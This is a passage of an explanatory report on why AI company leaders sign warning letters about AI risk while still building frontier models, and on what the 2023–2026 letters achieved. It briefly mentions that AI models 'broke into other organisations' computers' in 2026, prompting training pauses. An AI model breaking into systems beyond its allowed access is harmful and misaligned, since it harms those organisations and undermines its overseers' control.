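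In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the pace of AI development. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter wanted to continue at the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by several percentage points, even if the sample was random.

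### Leaders who sign and keep building

Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 and Pacing the Frontier in 2026, while Anthropic kept building more capable models. Many people dismiss such signatures as empty talk. Ghaffary writes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics have often dismissed leaders' warnings as advertising, or as a way to get regulation that suits the biggest companies. Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Clark in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

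The July letter gives this suspicion some support. The signers asked for tools that could one day slow the whole industry, challengers as well as leaders, and promised nothing themselves. On 28 August, a month after Pachocki and Chen signed, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan.

The other explanation is that leaders fear the technology and expect someone worse to build it if they stop. Musk has similarly said that he is taking part because others would build superintelligence without him. At the World Economic Forum in early 2026, Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). On this view, a company that stops alone loses its influence without removing the danger.

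Some leaders expressed these fears before they could profit from them. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Coxon's claim that executives sound milder in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for many years, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking.

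A frightened leader who distrusts his rivals would sign and keep building, and so would a cynical one who wants favourable rules, so doing both does almost nothing to show which explanation is right. The older statements and the private remarks are better evidence, and they make it likely that at least some of these leaders are sincere.

Sincere leaders may still be wrong about their rivals. Suppose a careful company believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival reaches superintelligence first and 10% if the company does. If it stays in the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But its presence also makes everyone hurry. If that adds three percentage points, the risk is 18% and the company should stay, but if it adds six, the risk is 21% and it should leave. Nobody can measure how much risk the hurry adds, and a leader whose fortune depends on staying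 has a strong incentive to guess low.

Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could simply stop. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are truly concerned but calls its mission hypocritical, arguing that a cautious company that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

A leader could give stronger evidence by accepting a disadvantage that rivals do not share. Anthropic says it delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026. They also had commercial reasons, since their models had just broken into other organisations' computers and both companies were preparing to go public. A long delay in a year without an embarrassing incident would be more convincing.

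### What the letters led to

None of the leading companies paused in response to the March 2023 letter. Eight days after the extinction statement, the British government announced that it would host the first international summit on AI safety. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement, so the statement may have added little to what they had already told him.

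OpenAI dropped its lifelong ban on criticism before "A Right to Warn" appeared, so the letter did not cause that change. A 2025 California law required the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, much as the signers had asked. The signers drew attention to the problem, but their letter was more than a year old by then, and legislators had other reasons to act.

Nolan describes the training pauses of 2026 as partly a response to the July letter. The companies were investigating the break-ins at the time, and that alone would probably have made them pause. Amodei's call in September for a slower pace was closer to the letter in content, but he had signed the letter and had held similar views for years.

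More direct effects may still come. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that by early December Amodei had published a second essay setting out five things AI legislation should include, and that OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testifying under oath would be riskier for employees than signing a letter, but it would let legislators question them.

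By late November, Pachocki had also gone beyond the text he signed by proposing limits for the whole industry. By then OpenAI had suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Regulators would need a measure like this to enforce a limit, so it is one of the technical tools the signers had requested. But OpenAI would give up little by proposing it unless it accepted a limit before its rivals did.
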